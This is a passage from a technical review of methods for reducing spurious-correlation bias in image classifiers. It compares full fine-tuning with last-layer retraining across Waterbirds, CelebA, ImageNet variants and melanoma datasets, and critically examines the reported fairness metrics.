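Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with pretrained vision transformers. They trained a network from scratch and recorded how its accuracy on altered images rose with its accuracy on ordinary ones. They then measured how far the pretrained models exceeded that trend after full fine-tuning. For example, if networks trained from scratch usually score 60% on altered images when they score 80% on ordinary ones, a pretrained model that scores 70% on altered images and 80% on ordinary ones has a ten-point advantage.

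In one test, half of the fine-tuning images had a colour tint specific to their class, the other half had random tints, and all the test images had random tints. Pretraining gave almost no advantage there, but it gave a large one when the test images were upside down, which never happened in the fine-tuning data. When 90% of the fine-tuning images had the class-specific tint, pretraining helped somewhat with the random tints too, perhaps because the model could learn more from the few exceptions. Waterbirds is closer to this case, since its correlation holds for 95% of the training images, and ImageNet pretraining helped greatly there.

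Pretraining and debiasing can also complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on satellite images from later years, in the region where the model did worst. Pretraining improved this accuracy, and so did retraining the last layer on region-balanced images. The two methods corrected mostly different errors, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

### Fine-tuning on 64 debiased images

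If pretraining already helps a model handle unfamiliar faces, the fine-tuning set may not need to be large or varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on blond hair in CelebA. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. The blond and non-blond images therefore had the same mix of ages, hairstyles and other attributes.

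A CLIP vision transformer fully fine-tuned on these 64 images achieved high accuracy and did much better on the worst group than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, although the 64 images included no men. Networks trained from scratch on edited images also relied less on gender, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Using unedited images of equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, but less well.

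Salman and colleagues' age classifier was also fine-tuned only on images of women, yet it stayed biased. The starting models probably explain the difference. The age classifier started from a network that had learned to treat men as old, and images of women could not correct that. CLIP had not been trained on CelebA's link between gender and hair colour, so there was less to correct. The 64-image result therefore supports replacing a biased fine-tuning set, but not using this method to repair a model already trained on one.

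Sixty-four images were also not quite enough to run the method, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 different sets of that size. A developer with only one set would have to choose the settings another way.

### Balanced synthetic images first

Another approach is to train on balanced data first. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate equal numbers of images for every group, trained a ResNet-50 on them, and then fully fine-tuned it on real, biased images.

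They kept real and synthetic images apart because mixing them creates a new spurious feature. If a developer balances Waterbirds by adding synthetic landbirds on water, most synthetic images with water will show landbirds, while most real ones will show waterbirds. A network that can detect traces of the generator can then combine them with the background to guess the label.

They tested the order of the stages on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds. The figures are percentages, averaged over several strengths of bias.

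| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2 | 77.0 |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 |

In the third row, fully fine-tuning a biased model on a balanced external dataset that differs from the test images nearly doubled worst-group accuracy. Training on real images last raised it further, even though those images were biased. On smiling faces, pretraining on synthetic images raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 82.3%, but only to 69.6% when the synthetic images had the same bias as the real ones.

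Qraitem and colleagues acknowledged that the final stage may bring some of the bias back. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2026), Basu, Gupta and colleagues therefore froze the feature extractor after the synthetic stage and fitted only the last layer to the real images. They used the entire biased training set, sampling the classes equally but not the groups.

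They also tried to make the synthetic images more realistic. Their simplest method used Stable Diffusion unchanged. The method that did best on average divided each group's real photographs into clusters and fine-tuned a separate generator on each cluster. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the severe versions, 99.9% of the training images follow the spurious correlation. The UTKFace task here is to recognise gender, with age as the spurious feature.

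| Dataset | Standard training | Qraitem and colleagues, all layers | Basu and colleagues, last layer, unchanged generator | Basu and colleagues, last layer, clustered generators | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 88.1 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, severe | 29.0 | 57.3 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 23.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 68.9 | 76.4 | 84.1 | 88.9 |
| CelebA, severe | 31.7 | 22.8 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 27.2 |
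| UTKFace | 74.3 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 81.6 |
| UTKFace, severe | 31.0 | 55.0 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 30.5 |

With the unchanged generator, last-layer fitting beat full fine-tuning on five of the six datasets, and by an average of 2.4 points on the three original ones. Basu and colleagues credited the last-layer stage, but they also used different prompts, filtered out the poorer synthetic images, sampled the classes equally and added a loss that groups images of the same class.

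Their results before and after the real-image stage suggest that these other changes mattered more. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy on the original datasets, first after the synthetic stage and then after the real one.

| Dataset | Qraitem and colleagues, all layers | Last layer, unchanged generator | Last layer, clustered generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.3 → 69.5 | 65.4 → 74.6 | 87.4 → 88.1 |
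| CelebA | 48.9 → 68.9 | 78.3 → 76.4 | 83.9 → 84.1 |
| UTKFace | 66.1 → 67.4 | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.9 → 76.0 |

Full fine-tuning on biased real images raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, by 24 points on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA. It ended lower on those two because it started much lower. Last-layer fitting with the unchanged generator reduced worst-group accuracy slightly on CelebA and clearly on UTKFace. These figures do not show that full fine-tuning brought the bias back, though the benefit of training on real photographs could hide some relearning.

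The 22.8% on the severe version of CelebA looks more like a failure of full fine-tuning, but something besides relearned bias had probably gone wrong, because average accuracy across the groups was only 47.7%. A model would get 50% by giving every image the same answer. To test their claim properly, Basu and colleagues needed to fine-tune every layer of their own pretrained network on the same biased images.

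They compared full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining on the same balanced set of real images, made by cutting every group in the training set to the size of the smallest. Both methods started from the network pretrained on clustered synthetic images. Worst-group accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Balanced images per group | Last layer, all biased images | Last layer, balanced images | All layers, balanced images |
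|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| UTKFace | 103 | 76.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

With the same starting network and the same balanced images, full fine-tuning matched last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and beat it by 4.9 points on CelebA and 4.4 on UTKFace. The sizes of these gains are uncertain, because the CelebA difference amounts to about nine photographs of blond men and the UTKFace results varied by up to 2.6 points between runs. The extractor had been trained for this task only on synthetic images, so full fine-tuning could also improve it by adapting it to real ones. Last-layer retraining worked better with the full biased set than with the balanced one on all three datasets, probably because the biased set was much larger and the extractor had already learned from balanced images.

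## Full fine-tuning tested on images unlike its training images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed features, but full fine-tuning changes them. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how this change can harm predictions on images unlike those used for fine-tuning. They started with a general pretrained extractor and a new last layer, not a biased classifier. Below, "familiar" images are new images from the same source as the fine-tuning set, and "unfamiliar" images are from a different source.

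### How the features and the last layer come apart

Kumar and colleagues analysed a network in which both parts are linear. The extractor is a matrix B that turns an input x into k features, and the last layer is a list of weights v, so the score is v · Bx. With a squared-error loss, each small step of gradient descent changes the two parts in proportion to

change in v: Σ (yᵢ − v · Bxᵢ) Bxᵢ

change in B: Σ (yᵢ − v · Bxᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

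Every term in the second sum ends with a fine-tuning input, xᵢᵀ. If a direction u is orthogonal to all these inputs, then xᵢᵀu = 0, so training never changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions spanned by the fine-tuning images.

The last layer has no such limit, because v multiplies the features of every input. By the end of training, v suits the features that have changed, but the network also applies it to features that have not. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

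### A two-dimensional example

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the extractor outputs one feature, with B = (0.8, 0.6). The correct score is 0.75 times this feature, or 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂, so the pretrained feature is perfect and the network only has to learn the number 0.75. In every fine-tuning input, x₂ is zero. The last-layer weight v also starts at zero.

Last-layer retraining must satisfy 0.8v = 0.6, so v = 0.75. The score is then correct for every input, including those with a non-zero x₂.

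Full fine-tuning can also change the first entry of B, which we can call b. The second entry stays at 0.6. Fitting the data requires vb = 0.6, which many pairs of v and b satisfy. To find the pair that training reaches, we need a second equation. With very small steps, the quantity v² − |B|² never changes, so the last layer cannot grow unless the extractor changes too. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1, and therefore

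v² − (b² + 0.36) = −1

The solution is b = 1 and v = 0.6.

| | B | v | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Last-layer retraining | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Full fine-tuning | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Both methods fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. But full fine-tuning enlarged the feature along the first axis, so a smaller last-layer weight was enough there. The feature kept its old size along the second axis, so the smaller weight makes the score there 20% too low. Stopping early would not help, because the score at (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.36 during training and never reaches the correct value of 0.45.

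### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem assumes a linear network, squared error and very small training steps. Inputs have d dimensions. The fine-tuning inputs span only m dimensions, with m < d − k, while the unfamiliar inputs vary in every dimension. (The example just misses m < d − k, but adding a third coordinate that has no effect on the score would satisfy it without changing the numbers.) The pretrained features must also be close to a set of ideal features that works for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and must not lie entirely within the directions the fine-tuning inputs span.

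Under these assumptions, the error of full fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs has a lower bound that holds throughout training. The bound is higher when the last layer starts further from the ideal one, as it usually does with random or zero weights. It is lower when the pretrained features are worse, and with poor enough features it is negative and therefore uninformative. As the features approach the ideal, the error of last-layer retraining becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.

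Full fine-tuning does better than last-layer retraining on images like its training images, though it does worse on unfamiliar ones. If the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning can adjust them until they fit exactly, while last-layer retraining is left with some error.

*FACT* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label for fine-tuning, repeats the derivation to argue that last-layer retraining is usually better, but acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification.

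### The comparison on ten datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction with real networks. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of pretraining for the other datasets. They chose the training settings by accuracy on images similar to the training images. Besides full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining, they tried a combination that first trains the last layer alone and then fine-tunes every layer. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the ImageNet results for the combined method come from the conference version of their paper.

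| Fine-tuning images → unfamiliar test images | Full fine-tuning | Last layer | Last layer, then all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL, another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 classes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches → photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
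| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A, photographs that often fool classifiers | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| **Average, unfamiliar images** | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
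| **Average, familiar images** | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Last-layer retraining did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar test sets. The two exceptions were the close replicas, whose images are very similar to the training images. On familiar images, full fine-tuning was about two points better on average.

Last-layer retraining's seven-point average advantage on unfamiliar images comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it leads by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven test sets, it averages 66.6% and full fine-tuning averages 65.3%. Last-layer retraining therefore does better fairly consistently when the shift is large, but the size of its advantage varies a lot.

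On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was less accurate than last-layer retraining even on familiar sketches (84.5% compared with 89.4%), which the theory does not predict. Kumar and colleagues suggested that the training set, with about 20,000 images, was too small, and this may also explain part of the gap on unfamiliar images. A small training set cannot fully explain the gaps on other datasets, since ImageNet has over a million training images.

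The result also depended on the quality of the pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on Living-17 with an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower. With this network, full fine-tuning reached 71% on unfamiliar animals and last-layer retraining reached 66%.

### Does distortion explain the results?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether full fine-tuning did worse only because it overfitted, a problem that stopping at the right moment should fix. They used the unfamiliar test images to choose each method's settings, including when to stop training, which a developer could not do. Full fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, but last-layer retraining still led with 67.1%. The order changed only on the satellite images, where full fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%.

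They also measured how far each image's features moved during full fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The features of familiar images moved further on four of the five datasets, and the satellite images were again the exception.

The difference is in the predicted direction but small. In the linear model, features in unfamiliar directions do not move at all, but here the unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as the familiar ones. Real photographs of different animals share edges, colours and textures, so they are never completely at right angles to each other. The distances also do not measure whether a movement was harmful. They are consistent with feature distortion but do not establish that it caused the whole loss of accuracy.

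*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* argues that distortion is only part of the explanation and that simplicity bias, the tendency to learn easy features first, also matters.

### Why training the last layer first helps

In the two-dimensional example, training the last layer first gives v = 0.75. The error is then zero, so both gradients are zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same happens in their linear model whenever the pretrained features are perfect. With imperfect features, some error remains for full fine-tuning to correct, but the last layer starts out needing much less change, so the extractor should move less too. They could not prove how well the combined method does in this more realistic case.

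The measurements support the explanation. On Living-17, the features of familiar images moved an average of 0.0011 with the combined method and 0.0188 with full fine-tuning alone. The combined method had the highest average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images and required little extra computation.

Retraining the last layer and then fine-tuning the whole model has a less general advantage over last-layer retraining alone than the averages suggest. About three-fifths of its total gain across the ten test sets came from STL (5.6 points) and CIFAR-10.1 (10.8 points). On Entity-30 it was 0.9 points behind, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as the best method on all ten. When they repeated the Living-17 test with two CLIP models, it was again slightly behind on unfamiliar images, with 77.0% against 78.6% for one model and 86.1% against 87.6% for the other.

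Another way to protect the features is to use a higher learning rate for the last layer than for the rest. Kumar and colleagues tried a rate ten times higher on Living-17. This closed part of the gap between full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining, but training the last layer first worked better.

More recent theory supports training the last layer faster than the rest of the network when the pretrained extractor lacks a useful feature. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a task where the pretrained network has all but one of the several features it needs. Retraining the last layer cannot supply the missing feature. Training the last layer before the rest also left some test error in this setting, because the existing features are reweighted to compensate for the missing one. If the last layer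 instead adapts almost instantly throughout fine-tuning, the network learns the new feature and keeps the old ones. The number of examples this takes grows with the input's dimension but not with the number of features already learned. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and features at right angles to one another, so it shows what is possible more than how to fine-tune a model on photographs.

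A developer debiasing a trained classifier starts from a different point than Kumar and colleagues did, because the classifier already has a fitted last layer. Full fine-tuning then resembles the second stage of the combined method and should distort the features less. But if the old last layer relies heavily on the background, it still has to change a lot, and the feature extractor will probably change with it. Refitting the last layer on balanced images before updating the other layers would reduce this risk.

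### ImageNet-RIB: a fitted last layer does not always protect the features

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, tested models that already had a fitted last layer. All their main models had finished training on ImageNet, some after pretraining on a much larger collection. The benchmark uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted photographs and objects seen from unusual viewpoints. Hwang and colleagues adapted each model to one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The table shows the average change in accuracy after adaptation, in percentage points.

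| Model and earliest pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Last layer | Last layer, then all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| Vision transformer, OpenAI's 400 million images | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| Vision transformer, LAION-2B (2 billion images) | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |
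| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −5.2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |

Before adaptation, the LAION-2B model was more accurate than the ImageNet-only transformer on all eight variants. Full fine-tuning cut its average accuracy from about 60% to a little over 20%, while the ImageNet-only transformer stayed above 40%. Last-layer retraining avoided nearly all of this loss.

A randomly initialised last layer cannot be the cause of the collapse, because these models had a fitted one, and training the last layer first barely helped. Full fine-tuning on ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set led to a similar collapse, so the stylised images were not necessary either. Hwang and colleagues also found that the collapsed models did not learn their new images faster than the others, which they took as evidence against early overfitting.

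When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet's training images, smaller subsets caused greater losses on both ordinary and altered images. They used one learning rate for every model in the main comparison, which may have suited some models poorly, but they report that the losses on small subsets persisted with other learning rates and training lengths. Why models with more pretraining data lose more remains unexplained.

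In two rows, last-layer retraining did worse than full fine-tuning. With the ResNet-50, it lost twice as much, so freezing the extractor does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar images. With the ImageNet-only transformer, full fine-tuning came out slightly ahead, partly because three of the eight variants are altered versions of the same validation images. A model fine-tuned on the corrupted versions scored 92.2% on the cartoon versions, up from 66.2%. Without the runs that fine-tuned on corrupted photographs, the average gain from full fine-tuning falls from 1.3 points to 0.6, about the same as the 0.4 from last-layer retraining.

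### Newer pretrained models

Fine-tuning a large model on many images does less damage. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two CLIP transformers on all of ImageNet and tested them on four of its variants. The smaller model's average accuracy on the variants was 59.5% before fine-tuning and 59.1% after. The larger model's fell from 72.0% to 65.2%, although its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose from 75.6% to 84.7%. These losses are far smaller than the 38-point loss in ImageNet-RIB, which is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' finding about the size of the fine-tuning set.

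Full fine-tuning did no clear harm in a recent test with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, but it brought no improvement and required far more computation than keeping the extractor frozen. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) fine-tuned every layer of the model on 720,000 real and AI-generated images, then tested whether it could recognise fakes on an unfamiliar benchmark. Accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 75.1% over ten epochs, compared with 75.0% for the frozen extractor.

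Full fine-tuning did much worse with only 5,123 training images. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained models to find manipulated regions in images. Full fine-tuning of two smaller DINOv3 models was unstable and produced average F1 scores of 0.221 and 0.110, where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to the loss of pretrained knowledge when there are too few images to train so many weights.

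Full fine-tuning can be much better than last-layer retraining when the task is specialised and the test images resemble the training images. *DinoDental* (2026) adapted DINOv3 to dental images. On one classification dataset, accuracy was 78.0% with a frozen extractor and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. In an experiment in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), training only the last layer gave a validation AUC of 0.595, the lowest of the strategies tried and not far above chance.

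These results fit Kumar and colleagues' two conditions fairly well. Frozen features are competitive when they already suit the task and the test images are unfamiliar, but they do badly when the task needs features the model didn't learn in pretraining. One option between the two methods is to update only a few layers. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* finds that the best layers to update depend on the kind of shift.

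### Accuracy on unfamiliar images is not the same as fairness

All the earlier comparisons average over images, which can hide large differences between groups. Full fine-tuning may also teach the model the correlations in the images used for fine-tuning, as it did with face attributes.

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy by group. They took a CLIP model that had been fully fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds images without any training on that dataset. It was less accurate than the original CLIP on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, apparently because fine-tuning on a general dataset had made it rely more on the background. Their method, StarFT, adds misleading phrases such as "in the mountains" to the class descriptions during fine-tuning, and penalises the model if its responses to them diverge from the original model's. They report gains of 14.3% in worst-group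 accuracy and 3.0% in average accuracy on Waterbirds. They did not test last-layer retraining.

Two other recent papers also do not compare full fine-tuning with last-layer retraining by worst-group accuracy on a current vision model. Holstege and colleagues measured the worst-group accuracy of last layers fitted to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on Waterbirds and CelebA, but did not fine-tune the whole network. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy only for a dataset of online comments.

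The linear model does suggest how distortion could create a difference between groups. Take the core feature c and the spurious feature s from the earlier bird example, and suppose that the pretrained extractor outputs c alone, which is ideal. If every fine-tuning image shows a bird on its usual background, c and s are always equal. Last-layer retraining then gives the correct score, c. Full fine-tuning moves the extractor along the direction where c and s rise together, and with v starting at zero it ends with a score of about

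0.85c + 0.15s

The network has started to use the background even though its original feature was perfect. A waterbird on water still scores 1, but a waterbird on land scores 0.71. The network still classifies the bird on land correctly in this noise-free example, but the margin is smaller, so noise would cause more errors in that group.

If the external dataset has equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, the same calculation gives exactly c for both methods. Balancing the dataset therefore removes this source of harm.

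## Melanoma classifiers debiased on one image collection and tested on others

Group balancing does not remove other differences between the external dataset and the test images, such as the camera and the mix of diseases. These differences are large in dermatology. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC challenge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its per-class accuracies) of 82.0% on a familiar benchmark, but 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) tested existing classifiers on a new collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), and found lower AUCs than on the original test sets. Dark skin tones and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop.

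Xue and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining on melanoma classifiers. They trained ResNets on images from the 2017, 2019 and 2020 ISIC challenges, used the 2018 images as the external dataset after removing overlaps, and tested the resulting models on four other collections. They also drew group-balanced subsets from the external dataset, with 4,024 images for skin tone and 9,084 for gender.

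### How the collections differ

| Collection | Role | Kind of image | Images | Malignant | Benign images per malignant one | Light to dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2017, 2019, 2020 | Original training | Dermoscopic | 46,938 | 3,796 | 11 | 6:1 |
| ISIC 2018 | External | Dermoscopic | 9,925 | 1,107 | 8 | 4:1 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Test | Clinical photograph | 16,576 | 2,157 | 7 | 2:1 |
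| DDI | Test | Clinical photograph | 657 | 171 | 3 | 2:1 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Test | Smartphone photograph | 1,495 | 52 | 28 | 19:1 |
| Atlas | Test | Dermoscopic | 1,012 | 252 | 3 | Not recorded |

Dermoscopic images are close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Pacheco, Lima and colleagues (2020) instead collected ordinary smartphone photographs of lesions for *PAD-UFES-20*. Every collection that Xue and colleagues used for gender has about equal numbers of men and women.

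The meaning of "malignant" also differs between test collections. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* lists 52 melanomas, 1,037 other skin cancers and 1,209 images of other conditions in the full PAD-UFES-20. Xue and colleagues' version has 52 malignant and 1,443 benign images, so only melanoma can count as malignant, and at least 234 of the "benign" images must show another cancer. But their 171 malignant images in DDI match that collection's total for all cancers. Flagging a carcinoma as malignant is therefore scored as correct on DDI but as an error on PAD-UFES-20.

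### Results with ResNet-50

Each cell below lists the results for the untouched model, full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining, in that order. The second column shows the accuracy of labelling every image benign.

| Test images and attribute | All benign | Accuracy | Reported AUC | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.870 | 0.719 / 0.703 / 0.579 | 0.521 / 0.522 / 0.513 | 0.175 / 0.151 / 0.145 |
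| DDI, skin tone | 0.740 | 0.744 / 0.727 / 0.646 | 0.646 / 0.618 / 0.561 | 0.129 / 0.206 / 0.120 |
| PAD-UFES-20, skin tone | 0.965 | 0.858 / 0.725 / 0.694 | 0.506 / 0.501 / 0.492 | 0.041 / 0.032 / 0.073 |
| PAD-UFES-20, gender | 0.965 | 0.858 / 0.725 / 0.964 | 0.506 / 0.501 / 0.482 | 0.0167 / 0.0730 / 0.0007 |
| Atlas, gender | 0.751 | 0.574 / 0.690 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.655 / 0.589 | 0.035 / 0.030 / 0.004 |

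Full fine-tuning improved every measure only on Atlas. On DDI it made every measure worse and widened the gap from 0.129 to 0.206. Last-layer retraining narrowed the gap in four of the five tests but lowered the reported AUC in all five.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Only the untouched model on DDI did better than labelling every image benign, and only by 0.004.

It is also unclear what "full fine-tuning" involved. Xue and colleagues first say that it used the loss with the fairness penalty, but later say that it used only the weighted cross-entropy, unlike the methods with a fairness term. The results suggest the second description is correct. On PAD-UFES-20, for all four ResNets they tried, the fully fine-tuned model has exactly the same accuracy and AUC in the skin-tone and gender tests. Separate penalties for skin-tone and gender differences would almost certainly have produced two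 different models. If the same model was used in both tests, the comparison with last-layer retraining changes the loss, and perhaps the balance of the images, as well as which layers are trained.

The widening on DDI also depends on the network. Xue and colleagues report similar trends across their four ResNets, but their supplementary results show otherwise for this test:

| Network | Untouched gap on DDI | Full fine-tuning | Last-layer retraining |
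|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.144 | 0.042 | 0.109 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0.171 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.129 | 0.206 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.140 | 0.106 | 0.163 |

With the other three networks, full fine-tuning narrowed the gap and did better than last-layer retraining. Some of this variation may be noise, because DDI has only 48 malignant images of the two darkest skin types, which seem to form the dark group here. If a model finds about half of the cancers in each group, the difference between the two true-positive rates has a standard error of about 0.085. Comparing two models on the same images removes part of that uncertainty, but probably not enough for a single change of 0.077 to be strong evidence of a real difference.

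### A classifier that calls almost everything benign

Last-layer retraining for gender on PAD-UFES-20 gives the smallest gap in the ResNet-50 results, 0.0007, and the highest accuracy in the table, 0.964, so the model is close to ideal on these two measures.

Of the 1,495 images, 1,443 are benign, so a model that labelled every image benign would be right on 96.5% of them and have a gap of exactly 0. An accuracy of 0.964 is about 1,441 correct answers, two fewer than that model would get. Xue and colleagues do not report how many melanomas their model found, so we can only infer that it labelled nearly every image benign, but the size of the gap supports this. With only 52 melanomas, finding one more in men than in women would normally change the gap by a few hundredths. A gap of 0.0007 means that the true-positive rates for men and women were practically identical, and the simplest explanation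 is that both were zero.

The reported AUC of 0.482 also fits this reading, though it may not be an AUC. A model that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 0.5, yet after last-layer retraining for gender, ResNet-18 has a reported AUC of only 0.375 on Atlas, far below chance. Its accuracy there is 0.749, almost exactly what a model would get by calling every image benign. The reported AUCs look more like the average of two precisions, the share of "benign" answers that are correct and the share of "malignant" answers that are correct. A model that finds no melanomas on PAD-UFES-20 has a precision of about 0.965 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant", which average 0.483. The same calculation gives 0.375 on Atlas. Averaging precisions also accounts for the 0.876 that the team's own method, masked fine-tuning, reached on Atlas with an accuracy of 0.752, since a model that correctly called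 one image malignant and all the others benign would get both numbers.

If this reading is correct, the "AUC" column does not measure how well the models rank images and cannot be compared with AUCs from other work. We can also use this reading to estimate roughly how retraining changed the predictions on PAD-UFES-20. The original model's accuracy of 0.858 and average precision of 0.506 imply that it detected about 8 of the 52 melanomas and produced about 168 false positives. The retrained model detected none and produced about two false positives.

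The AUC for last-layer retraining on Atlas is also uncertain because Xue and colleagues report 0.589 in the main results and 0.389 in the supplement, with the same accuracy in both places. The lower figure would fit a model that found one of the 252 malignant lesions and raised 28 false alarms. Both figures are below the untouched model's 0.614, so only the size of the drop is uncertain.

The class weights may be one reason retraining produces such a model, even though they make rare melanomas count more heavily in the loss. As described earlier, they give the positive and negative images the same total weight, NₚNₙ/(Nₙ + Nₚ). If the features are of no use to the last layer, its loss is therefore lowest when it gives every image a probability of 0.5, which also satisfies the fairness penalty perfectly. Because 0.5 is the usual cut-off between the two answers, a slight change in the features,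 such as the one from dermoscopic images to smartphone photographs, could push nearly every image to the same side. Xue and colleagues do not report the probabilities, which would show whether this happened.

### Why a gap measure rewards this

A model that always gives the same answer has no gap, as in the earlier example of calling every patient healthy. Zietlow and colleagues had warned of this two years before the melanoma study. They tested existing fairness methods, including oversampling, fairness penalties and adversarial training, which tries to remove information about gender from the model, on 13 attributes in CelebA. They compared each method with the same network trained without it. Every method lowered accuracy for the worse-served gender, and most also lowered the true-positive rate, which one of their fairness measures compares between groups.

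Their own method generates new training faces by blending similar real ones inside an image generator. An adaptive version adds faces to whichever group the network performs worst on in held-out images. The figures are percentages averaged over 32 attributes, with those for the untreated network listed first.

| Groups and training images | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
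|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10,000 images | 89.4 → 89.6 | 85.7 → 85.9 | 33.6 → 35.5 |
| Gender and label, 10,000 images | 85.7 → 84.9 | 62.2 → 64.4 | 28.2 → 19.8 |
| Gender and label, 160,000 images | 87.4 → 85.8 | 61.7 → 68.1 | 30.9 → 19.3 |

In the first row, the worse-served gender did slightly better, but the gap between genders grew. Someone choosing between the two models by the gap alone would have rejected the one with higher overall accuracy and better results for the worst group.

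Worst-group accuracy would reveal that the model misses melanomas only if the groups were also split by diagnosis. If the only groups were men and women, a model that labeled every lesion in PAD-UFES-20 benign would have a worst-group accuracy of around 96%, provided that the melanomas were split fairly evenly between them.

The cause probably differs from the one in Zietlow and colleagues' experiments, because large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, but a last layer has far too few weights to do that. The problem on PAD-UFES-20 more closely resembles the one in Mittelstadt and colleagues' lung-cancer example. When 96.5% of the images are benign, a model that never detects cancer scores very well on both equality and accuracy.

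### The five-fold rerun

Yan and colleagues, much the same team, later repeated the comparison more carefully. They pooled the ISIC images from 2017 to 2020, removed duplicates and split the remaining 56,863 into training and validation sets in five ways. The external images came from the validation set of each split, with about 3,600 in the balanced set for skin tone and about 11,000 in the one for gender. They trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B3, on each split. They used Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI for the skin tone tests, and Atlas and PAD-UFES-20 for the gender tests.

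The table below gives the equalised-odds gap, with the standard deviation across the five splits. Each of the three versions of full fine-tuning has its own column. The version with only a penalty used unbalanced images. The version with both balanced images and a penalty is the best match for last-layer retraining, which also used both.
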